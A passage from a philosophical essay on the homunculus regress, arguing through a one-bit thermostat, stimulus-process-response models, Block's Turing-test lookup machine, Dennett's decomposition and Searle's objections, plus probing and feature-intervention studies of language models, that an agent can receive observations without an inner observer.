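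An observer can also know things about a robot that never affect its behaviour. Pfeifer and Scheier note that a robot loses energy while it collects soda cans whether or not it knows this. An engineer with a voltmeter can tell that the battery is low, but the robot will respond by going to its charging station only if the voltage, or something that varies with it, affects its choice of action.

### Properties that a probe can find and a network ignores

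Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network, which makes it easy for an observer to know too much. Santoro and colleagues argue in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019) that the coding metaphor is an insufficient guide for building AI. As Brette reports, they say the richest insights have come from studying control, optimisation and learning instead. An agent's actions also affect which stimuli it meets next, so there is no fixed set to encode. But researchers who examine a finished network often ask what it encodes, and one of their main tools is the probe.

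A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. To look for tense, for example, they run many sentences through a language model, label each as past or present, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense in Shannon's sense. The researchers are in the position of Brette's experimenter, since they supplied the labels and can see both the labels and the activations.

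In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy asked whether recovering a property with a probe shows that the network uses it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some versions of the training data, a grammatical property such as tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. Much of the information about it came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with, rather than from training on the task. In further experiments with artificial data, probes could even recover a property that the researchers had added as random noise, with accuracy considerably better than chance.

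In *Amnesic Probing*, also from 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They worked with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words. They trained a simple probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's activations, and repeated this until no such probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. Since removing any directions might harm its predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

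With the whole text visible, BERT originally gave the right word about 94 percent of the time. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced this to about 62 percent, while removing random directions reduced it only to about 90 percent. A probe could identify the places where phrases begin with about 85 percent accuracy, but removing this information left BERT's accuracy at about 94 percent. Across the properties studied, a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much that property mattered to BERT's predictions.

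The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a more complicated trace of phrase beginnings might have remained and helped with this task, but the trace that the probe found was not needed.

### Changing the trace

Deleting a trace shows whether a network needs it, but replacing it with a different one can show more, because the researcher can predict what the network should do next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made such replacements in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. They first broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to be active for a recognisable subject, such as Texas.

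Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Features related to Texas were active as it did so, although the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. A probe might have found this too. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. Substituting features for Georgia produced Atlanta, and features for the Byzantine Empire produced Constantinople, though some replacements had to be stronger than others to change the answer.

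They also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhyming words were active before the model began the second line. The researchers put in features for a different word at that point in 25 poems, and in about 70 percent of cases the model wrote a line that ended with the new word. Random damage is unlikely to produce the right state capital or a line that leads up to a chosen word, so these results are much better evidence that the model uses the features than a fall in accuracy would be.

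Interventions can still mislead. An experimenter who warms a thermostat's plastic case while pressing a long-unused test switch that turns on the heater might wrongly conclude that the thermostat responds to the warmth of its case. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that the same thing can happen in a language model. A change to the model's activations may alter a trace that has no effect on the output and also activate a normally inactive pathway that does change it.

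Brette has a more general worry about interventions. In an office with ten parking spaces and twelve employees, any one employee who arrives earlier will find a space, so an experiment would show that arrival time matters. If the boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, two people will still be without a space. The experiment correctly shows what happens when one employee arrives earlier and the others keep to their habits, but it doesn't explain how the car park works. Similarly, an intervention on a network can show that a trace makes a difference without explaining everything that produces the behaviour.

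This suggests a test for the narrower question of whether an agent uses some piece of information. Under this test, a system is sensitive to X only if changing its internal trace of X changes what it does. The trace is whatever inside the system varies with X. The change should stay within the trace's normal range and have a different effect from an equally large random change.

The timing of the change also matters. Since the thermostat needs two cold readings in a row, flipping its stored bit when the new reading is 0 has no effect on the heater, then or later. If the new reading is 1, flipping the bit turns the heater on or off. An experimenter who flipped the bit only on warm days would wrongly conclude that the thermostat didn't use its memory. The same would happen if the device kept a spare copy of the bit and the experimenter changed only one of them. A negative result is therefore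 weak evidence until someone has changed every copy in situations where the bit could affect the heater.

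## Describing an agent by stimulus, process and response

An experimenter can test whether a system uses a piece of information by changing something inside it and watching what it does next. The test relies on a pattern in which outside events change the inside of a system, which then helps determine its actions. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have used this pattern to describe animals and machines under various names, including stimulus-organism-response, input-processing-output and finite transducer. "Stimulus-process-response" is a convenient label for all of them. Most of the people who developed these descriptions had other aims, but their descriptions let us say that an agent receives a sensation without assuming that there is a receiver inside it.

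### From stimulus and response to information processing

Early experimental psychologists studied sensations by asking trained observers to report their own. *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (Watson, 1913) argues that this method had failed. Psychologists could not agree even on how many colour sensations there are, and anyone who failed to repeat a colleague's finding was likely to be told that his introspection was untrained. Watson wanted a psychology that never used words such as "consciousness", "mind" or "imagery". It would study the connections between responses and stimuli, where a stimulus is anything that may excite activity in a receptor. In a finished psychology, one could predict the response from the stimulus and infer the stimulus from the response.

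He had studied wild birds on the Tortugas, a group of islands off Florida. He couldn't control their food, light or company, but he could control their behaviour to some extent by using the nest and the egg as stimuli. He didn't need to know how an egg looks to a bird to do this. This kind of description has no homunculus because it mentions nothing inside the bird.

The same stimulus often produces different responses. If a muscle gets an identical electric shock every two seconds, its contractions grow weaker as its chemistry changes. Watson knew that past habits influence present responses, but a list that pairs each stimulus with a response leaves out the past. One could count the sequence of earlier shocks as part of the stimulus, but then the list would need a separate entry for every possible sequence.

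Experiments on delayed reactions showed the problem clearly. The psychologist Walter Hunter trained animals to go to whichever of three boxes had a light above it, then held them back until the light had gone out, so that the boxes looked the same when he released them. Rats could choose correctly after delays of up to about five seconds, and in a similar test five-year-old children could do so after twenty minutes or more. Something in them must have preserved the effect of the light. In the rats it was partly their posture, since they had to keep their heads or bodies turned towards the correct box.

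Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, added the organism to the stimulus-response formula. New World Encyclopedia's *Robert S. Woodworth* dates his expression "stimulus-organism-response", or S-O-R, to the 1929 edition of his textbook, where he wrote that nobody can predict a response without knowing the organism as well as the stimulus. This was an advance, but the position of O is strange. O stands for the whole animal, yet it comes between the animal's stimulus and response, as if the animal were one stage of a process inside itself.

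*Woodworth, Robert S*, by Seward and Seward, quotes a longer formula from a later edition, W-S-Ow-R-W, in which W is the surrounding world and the small w is the organism's readiness for a particular situation and goal. Woodworth explains that the organism "receives stimuli and makes responses", with "the stimuli telling him something about the situation". This wording can suggest a homunculus, because telling normally requires a listener. The formula needed a letter for the organism's state, which can affect the response without a listener.

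Some critics thought the formula started in the wrong place. John Dewey had objected as early as 1896 that the stimulus does not come first, and Thurstone, in *The Nature of Intelligence*, wanted psychologists to begin with the person and what the person is trying to do. For example, someone walking to the office steps around a coal wagon because it is in the way, but ignores most of the shops. Such a purpose can count as part of the organism's state, since it lasts for a while and affects which stimuli the organism responds to.

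*Cognitive Systems* (Heylighen, 2014), lecture notes for a course in Brussels, describes how psychologists from the 1950s onwards adopted the computer's scheme of input, processing and output. They treated stimuli as information entering the mind and responses as its output, and mainly studied the operations in between. A computer's output depends on what is in its memory, so it was no longer puzzling that one stimulus could lead to several responses. Heylighen's example is the question "Do you believe me?", which gets different answers depending on what the questioner said earlier.

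Woodworth's O was a reminder that something inside the organism matters. With the computer as a model, psychologists could propose what it was, write it as a program and check whether the program behaved like a person. But they also replaced "stimulus" with "information", a word that can imply a reader.

### Two rules and five readings

The formal version needs none of these words. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, gives it while explaining functionalism, the theory that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A machine has a finite set of inputs, states and outputs, and two functions connect them. In the notation for agents, they are

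s′ = u(s, o)

a = p(s, o)

The update rule, u, and the output rule, p, are Poole and Mackworth's "remember" and "command" rules, and s′ is the next state. Block calls this kind of machine a finite transducer.

Block illustrates this kind of description with a machine that sells a Coke for two nickels. When the machine is in its first state, a nickel produces no drink but moves it to its second state. Another nickel then produces a drink and returns the machine to the first state. The two coins are alike, but the machine responds differently because it is in a different state each time. The states can be positions of a lever or voltages in a circuit, as long as coins move the machine between them in the right way. Block remarks that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything, although one might say that it "wants" five more cents when it is in the second state.

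This description differs from earlier behaviourism in two ways. Behaviourists such as Ryle thought that when we call a glass brittle, we say only that it breaks easily and do not name a cause of its breaking. They treated mental states the same way. In a transducer, inputs cause the state, which is a real condition of the machine, and the state causes outputs. The states also affect one another, since u takes one state and gives the next.

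In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes the contrast using if-then statements. A bare stimulus-response description consists of statements such as "if this input occurs, the system emits that output". A richer description also includes an internal state in the "if" part. The difference matters even in ordinary cases. A person who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one when someone offers it, but not if she believes it is full of axle grease.

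The thermostat with one bit of memory is about the smallest agent that needs both rules. For it, u(s, o) = o, and p(s, o) = s × o because the heater turns on only after two cold readings (1s) in a row. Suppose the memory starts at 0 and the sensor reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Step | Memory before (s) | Reading (o) | Heater (a) | Memory after (s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | off | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | on | 1 |
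| 3 | 1 | 0 | off | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | off | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | on | 1 |

The sensor outputs 1 at four steps, but the heater comes on at only two of them. The difference between steps 1 and 2 comes entirely from the memory. Nothing looks at the reading at any step. One component holds a voltage for a minute, and another lets current through to the heater when two voltages are high. The table and the circuit are enough to explain why the heater was on or off at every step, without adding a component that notices the cold.

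### Agents as catalysts

Heylighen and Beigi (2018), in *Mind outside Brain*, arrive at a similar description from systems theory, the study of how parts form organised wholes. They treat processes as more basic than things. A process, which they call a reaction, leads from one condition to another, and their examples include methane burning, a glass breaking on a hard floor, and a thermostat switching on the heating when the temperature is below 21 degrees. An agent, A, is something that must be present for a reaction to happen but that the reaction does not use up or change:

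A + X → A + Y

Chemists call something that appears on both sides of a reaction a catalyst. Heylighen and Beigi also write a dog eating meat as a reaction, with a dog and meat on the left and a dog and eaten meat on the right. Most agents take part in many reactions. For example, A turns X into Y but turns V into W. When Heylighen and Beigi say that agents have "sensations", they mean that agents act differently under different conditions, as A does.

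On this definition, condition X and the agent are both present, and Y follows. A sensation is not an object that travels from the world into the agent, so nothing has to receive X. An agent's "desires" are defined similarly, as the states that its reactions tend to lead to and that it returns to after a disturbance. This way of talking comes from Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

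There seems to be a conflict between this definition and memory. A catalyst comes out of its reaction unchanged, but a cold reading can change the thermostat's memory from 0 to 1. Heylighen and Beigi deal with the same difficulty in living things by separating an organism's organisation from its state. A cell is always breaking down its molecules and making new ones, while the network of reactions that makes them persists. Likewise, we can let A stand for the thermostat's wiring and count the memory bit among the conditions. The cold readings then give two reactions:

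A + (s = 0, o = 1) → A + (s′ = 1, heater off)

A + (s = 1, o = 1) → A + (s′ = 1, heater on)

Two more cover the warm readings. Every reaction leaves the wiring as it was, while some of them change the bit.

Heylighen's lecture notes call agents without an internal state "reactive". They always respond to the same stimulus in the same way, so a reactive thermostat could not produce the run in the table. Reactive agents can still do complicated things if their surroundings serve as memory. Heylighen describes a wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with each completed stage acting as the stimulus for the next. The first stimulus is a round hole. When someone makes a similar hole in the top of a nearly finished funnel, the wasp starts again and builds a second funnel on top of the first.

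According to Heylighen and Beigi, each incoming signal alters an agent's internal state, so the state comes to hold a partial memory of the sequence of past signals. A signal can therefore change the state without causing an outward response. At step 1 of the thermostat's run, for example, the memory changes but the heater stays off.

"Interpretation" here means only that a new signal's effect depends on the agent's state when the signal arrives. In the lecture notes, an orange, striped, cat-like shape calls for one reaction in a toyshop and another in an Indian jungle, because the rest of the scene has already changed the agent's state differently in each place. The thermostat also interprets a 1 in this sense, because a 1 turns the heater on after a cold reading but leaves it off after a warm one.

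Heylighen explains longer chains of processing with rules that trigger other rules. Seeing a banana leads to the condition "fruit", which leads to "edible", which leads to eating. He compares the agent's working memory to a message board where rules post their results for other rules to check. This metaphor could start the regress again, because a real message board has readers, but Heylighen also describes its equivalent in a bacterium. One gene leads to the production of a protein, which can turn another gene on or off without any gene having to read anything.

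Heylighen and Beigi's definitions of memory and interpretation require only that past inputs affect present responses. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitates a psychiatrist, mostly by searching for key words. It also stores sentences that contain words such as "my". If someone types "My boyfriend made me come here" and later types something without a key word, the program may print a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. This reply depends on a state left by an earlier input, so by these definitions the program has a memory and interprets what people type. Block says that it is totally without intelligence, which is compatible with its meeting the definitions.

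### Why no further receiver is needed

The regress argument depends on the premise that an inner state can have its effect only if something inside the agent receives it, in the same sense that the agent received the original stimulus. In the stimulus-process-response description, an agent receives an observation, o, when o sets its next state or its response according to u and p. This makes the premise harmless, because setting the state or response is itself the receiving, and no separate step of receiving has to follow.

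An agent receives an observation if a different observation would have led to a different next state or response. The agent's state doesn't have to change. At step 2 the thermostat's memory is 1 both before and after the reading, but the thermostat still receives the reading, because a reading of 0 would have cleared the memory and left the heater off. A thermostat whose rules ignored its sensor would still have an input, but it would receive nothing in this sense.

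The component that controls the heater receives the new value in the memory, because the value helps to set that component's state a minute later. The heater receives the component's output, and the room receives the heat. Asking what receives each thing therefore leads outwards from the sensor to the room, and does not restart the inward regress of little men, each of whom needed the very ability being explained. None of the thermostat's components has to receive anything in a richer sense than having its state set, so the explanation is not circular either.

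Under this description, the metal strip, the memory and the heater's control each receive the cold, because it sets the state of each in turn. The whole thermostat also receives it, because its next state and its action depend on the cold. There is no reason to single out one part as the real receiver.

People who write that an agent receives an observation at each time step are usually describing its inputs, and a definition in terms of u and p is complete for that purpose. The definition doesn't tell us whether the agent notices anything, so a critic who thinks noticing is the interesting sense of "receive" could object that it succeeds only by changing the subject.

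### The observer in the process box

Labelling a stage "process" explains nothing unless the description also specifies what happens in that stage. If the system is said to look at the input, work out what it means and decide what to do, the description still contains an observer, even though it separates the process from the input and output. The input-processing-output scheme is particularly prone to this problem because many of its usual stages, such as "pattern recognition" and "evaluation", have names that also describe what a whole person does.

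A description can avoid a hidden observer by stating the rules the process follows. For the thermostat, u and p fit in a table with four rows, none of which needs an observer. To explain a robot that recognises faces, someone has to break the process down into parts that need no intelligence. Block describes the aim as reaching operations like those of a digital computer, "so stupid" that an explanation can mention them without assuming what it is meant to explain. Until someone has done this, a process box only marks where an explanation is needed.

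Even complete rules do not prove that there is no homunculus inside the agent. If a manufacturer replaced the thermostat's circuit with a tiny clerk who watched two lamps and closed a switch when both were lit, the table of states and outputs would stay the same. Block discusses a far larger version, a body that looks and acts like a person's but is run by a network of homunculi who imitate the causal organisation of a human mind. He uses it to raise doubts about functionalism, since it is hard to believe that such a body has a mind of its own.

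The account of receiving still holds with a clerk inside the thermostat. His eyesight explains how this particular thermostat carries out its rules, but a circuit could carry out the same rules, so they don't require anyone to see. How the clerk himself sees is a separate question. A description by u and p therefore shows that an agent can receive observations without an inner observer, but one has to look inside the agent to find out whether it has one.

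### Stones that sense

If sensing is just acting differently under different conditions, many things sense. Heylighen and Beigi accept this, saying that a stone "feels" the force of gravity and that particles are sensitive to what happens around them. They are not entirely consistent, since a few pages earlier they call inert matter "insensitive" because it does not react to specific conditions with specific actions. But their considered view is that there is no formal test for where talk of beliefs and desires stops being appropriate, so they extend such talk to everything.

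Heylighen and Beigi defend this as useful. To predict where a ball will end up on a rough hillside, they suggest assuming that it desires to be at the bottom, senses the slope and intends to take the steepest way down. They say this would work better than calculating every collision with a stone or a tree. The prediction works because rolling balls lose energy and settle in low places. If the ball stops in a hollow halfway down, the shape of the hollow explains why, without any change in the ball's desires. They also argue that the two kinds of description are mathematically equivalent for simple systems, so the ball's "belief" about the slope adds no new fact about the ball.

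They also move too quickly from sensation to experience. They write that calling particles capable of sensation is equivalent to saying that they "experience" their situation. If "experience" means only that a particle's behaviour depends on its surroundings, this is true by definition. If it means that the particle notices or feels something, nothing in A + X → A + Y supports it. Later in the discussion they say that they care less about whether stones really have mental properties than about whether it helps to think of them that way, which is much easier to defend.

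Requiring an internal state may not exclude stones. Heylighen and Beigi class rocks among the agents that have none, but a stone left in the sun all afternoon is still warm in the evening, and the heat it gives to a hand depends on how sunny the afternoon was. Its temperature preserves the effect of earlier conditions, as the thermostat's memory does.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *What is consciousness?*, also by Heylighen, presents an ordinary thermostat as the simplest case of sensation, because it can distinguish only two values of one variable, but does not yet call it aware. It places awareness at the next level, where an agent's action depends on an internal state that combines past and present sensations with its goals. By that standard, adding one bit of memory would take a thermostat most of the way from sensation to awareness. This is a good reason to keep calling the bit a memory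 and to reserve "awareness" for systems that can't be adequately described without it.

A better way to exclude stones is to require that the state have a function, as Dretske and Millikan do for representation. The thermostat's memory bit has a function because an engineer put it there so that the heater would respond to lasting cold. Neither a designer nor a process of selection put warmth in the stone to keep track of sunshine. The objection is therefore serious against using stimulus and response to define which things perceive, but it barely weakens the narrower claim about what it means to receive an observation in a system that someone already has reason to treat as an agent.

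### Identical behaviour from different processes

Descriptions that leave out the process face a different problem, which Block's 1981 paper made famous. Block argues that two systems could behave exactly alike in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

Block's argument begins with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed period, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that anyone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers writing out and storing every one in which the machine's side is sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It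 would answer sensibly whatever the judge said. Block concludes that it would have no intelligence of its own, since the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if a judge could choose from only a thousand remarks at each turn, ten turns would allow 10³⁰ different sequences of remarks. But Block's claim is about what intelligence consists in, so the machine only needs to be possible in principle.

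The same method works for the thermostat on a smaller scale. A list of every possible history of readings, each marked "on" or "off", can replace its one bit of memory and two rules. For a run of up to five readings, the list needs 62 entries: 2 histories of one reading, 4 of two, 8 of three, 16 of four and 32 of five. For an hour, at one reading a minute, it needs more than two billion billion. The ordinary thermostat uses the same four-row table however long it runs.

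The two thermostats behave identically for those five readings. If an agent is described only as a function from histories to actions, as in the definition by Abel, Precup and colleagues, both thermostats get the same description. That description is adequate for many purposes, such as proving what the best possible agent could achieve, but it does not help us find out how an agent works or decide whether its internal processes matter.

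An engineer could easily tell the ordinary thermostat from the device with the long list by changing one entry in each. If she changes the thermostat's table entry for two consecutive cold readings, she changes what it does whenever they occur. If she changes the list's entry for 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, she changes what the device does after that history only. The ordinary thermostat has a single mechanism for responding to lasting cold, while the list stores each correct response separately.

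Putting the process back into the description answers only part of Block's objection, because the machine with the long list also has an update rule, u, and an output rule, p. Its state is the sequence of readings so far, u appends the latest reading, and p looks up the result. Writing down u and p therefore distinguishes the two devices only if we also examine what the states contain and how the rules produce their results.

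One can dispute Block's conclusion about the conversation machine, since its behaviour matches a person's for only an hour, after which it can't respond. Some people may also feel that a machine that could hold any conversation sensibly for an hour should count as intelligent, however it did so. Block does not think that unfamiliar processes rule out intelligence. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours but who write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So a difference in processing doesn't by itself show that only one of two systems is intelligent, and we would have to say which difference matters and why.

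The conversation machine receives the judge's remarks in the same sense as the thermostat receives its readings, whether or not the machine is intelligent. Each remark extends the stored sequence, which determines the reply. If the judge had typed something else, the machine would have gone to a different place in its collection.

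## Replacing an intelligent part with simpler parts

Block's conversation machine needs no intelligence while it runs, but only because its programmers did the thinking in advance. Nobody could prepare a robot for every possible camera image that way, so engineers usually divide the job of recognising things among parts that are each less capable than the robot. While they work out the details, they may describe a part as though it were a little observer. Several philosophers and psychologists think this is harmless if someone then explains that part by simpler ones, and so on down to parts that need no intelligence. Dennett calls this "discharging" the homunculus.

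### From little men to adding machines

The psychologist Fred Attneave made an early case for inner agents in a 1961 paper, *In Defense of Homunculi*. In passages that Nizami quotes, Attneave says that the regress begins "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If the eye sharpens an image before the homunculus gets it, for instance, the homunculus has less to do than the whole person. It could contain a smaller homunculus, which could contain another, as long as each has an outer layer of functions that the next one lacks. If the original job consists of a limited number of functions, the series of homunculi must end.

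Attneave was vague about how the innermost part would work. *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) imagines a little man in the head who keeps a library. To tie a shoe, he gets out the book on shoe-tying, reads an instruction to take one end of the lace in the left hand, and presses a button that sets wheels and levers moving. In a longer version, he calls a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. One of the foreman's workers searches the incoming signals for traces of shoelace, while another bends the fingers. Fodor calls the little man a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for abilities that psychologists cannot yet explain. Including him makes the gap obvious, but Fodor did not think this explained how people tie their shoes.

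Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) illustrates where the series of simpler parts should end with a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English, a passage quoted by Gessell and De Brigard (2018) in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. The programmer's first flow chart has boxes for evaluators, rememberers and overseers, which all sound like people. The programmer breaks each one down into less clever ones until the remaining workers only have to pick the larger of two numbers, at which point a machine can replace them. Dennett says that if the program works, we can be certain that no homunculi are left in the theory.

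William Lycan named this view homuncular functionalism and applied it to nature in general. For example, the heart is a part with a job when we explain circulation, but a structure with its own parts when we explain how it pumps. Lycan also wanted the members of each team to be "more specialized and less talented" than the whole. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, extracts three conditions from this literature. The parts must have different abilities from the whole, those abilities must be simpler, and the process must continue until the abilities are no longer mental.

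### Finding a doorway by adding numbers

Suppose a robot has a part that finds dark doorways in pale walls. One row of its camera image contains eight brightness values, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white:

80, 82, 12, 10, 11, 9, 81, 83

We can replace the doorway finder with a part that "sees" an edge from bright to dark in the first four values, a part that "sees" an edge from dark to bright in the last four, and a part that combines their results. The first edge unit multiplies its four inputs by the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 and adds the products. The second uses the weights −1, −1, 1 and 1. Their totals are:

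80 + 82 − 12 − 10 = 140

−11 − 9 + 81 + 83 = 144

Each unit outputs 1 if its total is over 100, and 0 otherwise, so here both output 1. The third unit adds the two outputs and starts the robot's motor if the sum is 2. On a blank wall, the totals would be close to 0. A shadow that darkens gradually, with values of 80, 70, 60 and 50, would give the first unit a total of only 40.

Adding and comparing don't require a clerk either, because a circuit can do both with switches that neither see an edge nor understand arithmetic. A digital circuit adds numbers in binary, one column at a time. In the first column, it carries a 1 only when both digits are 1. Two switches in a row can do this, because current gets through only if both are closed. Later columns also have to add any 1 carried in, which takes a few more switches. To compare a total with 100, the circuit subtracts the total from 100. The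 result is negative only if the total is over 100, and the digit that marks a negative number sets the output.

Animals have neurons that respond to similar patterns. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, describes some that respond to the kind of spatial change that may mark an object's contour. Artificial networks can also develop such units without engineers choosing the weights by hand. Antikythera's *Ourselves* notes that the first units in a convolutional network, a type often used for images, respond to patterns that closely resemble those that drive neurons early in the visual system.

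Whether the three units eliminate the doorway finder's homunculus depends on what the robot can do. They would give the same outputs for a black sofa against a white wall. If the robot also drives into sofas, the units may explain its behaviour completely. If it goes through doorways but steers around sofas, something else in it distinguishes the two, and a homunculus remains until someone explains how.

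Dennett's test, that a working program has no homunculi left, holds only if the program works without help. A robot that sends difficult images to a human operator still relies on a person. A program can also work without anyone being able to explain how. In a large trained network, simple arithmetic produces every output, so we know from the start that dividing the network into simpler parts will not end in an observer. But we may not know which groups of units do which jobs, and Dennett's flow charts were supposed to explain those middle levels.

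### Who says that it is a 1?

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), argues that decomposition never gets rid of the observer. His example is a computer that multiplies 6 by 8. At the top level, a homunculus knows how to multiply. Below him is a stupider one who can only add, then some who can only convert numbers to binary, and at the bottom are homunculi who just say "Zero one, zero one". Defenders of decomposition admit that the circuit doesn't really multiply, but they think it really does manipulate 0s and 1s. Searle replies that a circuit contains only voltages, and a voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as one. With an ordinary computer, the user does this. A brain has no outside user, so a theorist who says it computes has tacitly put a user inside it.

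Searle is right that nothing in a circuit determines which labels apply to it. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage means 1, the circuit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers call it an AND gate. If a low voltage means 1, the same circuit outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which makes it an OR gate.

Swapping the labels makes no difference to the robot, though. A high voltage from the doorway unit starts the motor whether we call it 1 or 0, and we can give the whole explanation in terms of voltages. Searle's own examples support this reply. He says that we define thermostats, unlike computers, by their physical effects. We can define a doorway finder in the same way, as a device that starts a motor when light falls on a camera in a certain pattern. He also cites a 1959 study of the frog's visual system,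 which describes nerve fibres that fire when a sharp edge moves into their field and stops, and that keep firing while the edge is there. Searle remarks that nobody complains that the researchers should have found out which program the frog was running. But the study explains part of the frog's vision by simpler parts, and the explanation needs no user. His objection counts against the claim that brains are computers by nature, but not against explaining a system by breaking it down into causal parts.

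The address is better known for Searle's claim that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the early word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matches the program's structure. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would also be finding doorways. Searle accepts that a stricter definition requiring the right causal relations between states could probably block this result. Pressing a different key in WordStar would have produced a different letter, and nothing comparable is true of the wall. As Preston points out, Searle considers the argument about observers more fundamental, and a stricter definition does not answer it.

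### Completely stupid knowers

Nizami, who finds hidden observers in neuroscientists' use of Shannon's theory, also thinks that Attneave and Dennett fail to remove them. Some of Nizami's objections take the word "homunculus" very literally. Nizami argues that a homunculus has all its owner's abilities by definition, so a stupider one is not a homunculus, and that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons. Both points are correct, but neither does much to weaken the case for replacing an intelligent part with simpler ones. We needn't call the simpler parts homunculi, and an edge unit is in a doorway finder the way a goalkeeper is in a football team. Nizami also asks what operates the functions that Attneave's lesser homunculus leaves out. Nothing operates the robot's edge units, which run as soon as the camera produces numbers.

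The more serious charge is that Attneave and Dennett try to reduce intentionality to things that lack it. Conscious Entities' *Jochen's Intentional Automata* (2016), a blog post, explains intentionality as being directed at something, or aboutness. Nizami points out that even Dennett's simplest workers pick the larger number or answer yes or no, as whole people do. He also cites the psychologist Terence McMullen, who considers the idea of "completely stupid knowers" self-contradictory. Another of his sources is the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who wrote in 1980 that nobody knew of any way to reduce the intentional to the non-intentional.

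McMullen's phrase is a contradiction only if the lowest-level parts know things, and two switches in a row don't. Dennett's wording does prompt the objection, but once we have described the subtraction, we can stop saying that anything "picks" a number. A task isn't mental just because people also do it, since a wedge can hold a door open too.

Margolis also insisted that Dennett explain the abilities of the whole "without remainder". This is a fair demand, but no general argument can meet it. For the doorway finder, we can meet it by describing the units and, if we want its output to be about doorways, adding a function of the kind Dretske and Millikan describe, such as getting the robot into the next room. Understanding English is a harder case. Programs that run on arithmetic now answer questions in English, so the task of answering can be broken down into simpler parts. The two sides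 would still dispute whether this breakdown leaves out some of the understanding.

Nizami's alternative is emergence, the idea that abilities such as comparing and deciding arise from the activity of enormous numbers of neurons, though no single neuron has them. One example is an ancient geared device that probably showed the positions of heavenly bodies. Its gears would have been useless separately. A defender of decomposition can agree with this, since neither edge unit can find a doorway alone. The two views conflict only if emergence means that the parts and their arrangement cannot explain the whole even in principle. Nizami suggests that true emergence may be incomprehensible, but this would remove the homunculus by giving up on explaining these abilities.

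Figdor criticises Dennett by arguing that parts may have the very ability they help to explain. For example, a machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. In psychology, Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of learning by prediction in 1981, and suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to whole animals. Equations like theirs give "predicts" a definite meaning at both levels, so using the word for both is not a fallacy. Figdor accepts that saying the parts have an ability too doesn't tell us what the ability is. Making the parts progressively stupider is therefore a good way to explain an ability, but a sound explanation doesn't have to do so.

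### Neurons that compete

Dennett came to think that his committee of idiots was too orderly. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still considers his 1978 account basically right, but says that he stopped the regress "at least one step too early". A computer circuit gets electricity however well it does its job, but he now thought that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that connect effectively and gain influence do better. He denied that individual neurons are conscious.

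One of Dennett's reasons is how readily brains reorganise. *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc* quotes a talk in which he mentions experiments by the neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone. People wore blindfolds for eight weeks, and their visual cortex started to adapt to reading Braille by touch. He compares the idle neurons to unemployed workers and asks what they gain by taking on the new job.

By 2017, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett no longer saw neurons as "obedient clerks". He now placed the parts without motives inside neurons, among proteins and the tiny tubes that help give a cell its structure. This doesn't restart the regress, because a neuron that "wants" energy doesn't therefore see a doorway or understand English, and the series still ends in something mindless.

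Dennett's new approach makes the flow charts harder to use. Gessell and De Brigard point out that psychologists divide memory from the top down, into parts such as encoders and retrievers, whereas Dennett now describes neurons from the bottom up, by what matters to them. A network of neurons might predict some property that isn't in the psychologists' account of remembering. Both descriptions could then be accurate even though nobody could match the boxes to the cells. This would be a serious problem for scientists who scan brains in search of a retriever, but it gives them no reason to bring back an inner observer. The doorway finder avoids the problem because we drew its flow chart first and chose the units to fit. A network that learned its own weights might not match any chart an engineer would draw.

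### A picture that looks at itself

The physicist Jochen Szangolies tries to make a representation its own user, rather than making its user simpler. He also explains why the regress of homunculi is worse than an ordinary loop. In the regress, the first homunculus understands nothing until all the others have understood, whereas in the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, the first squeal doesn't depend on the later ones.

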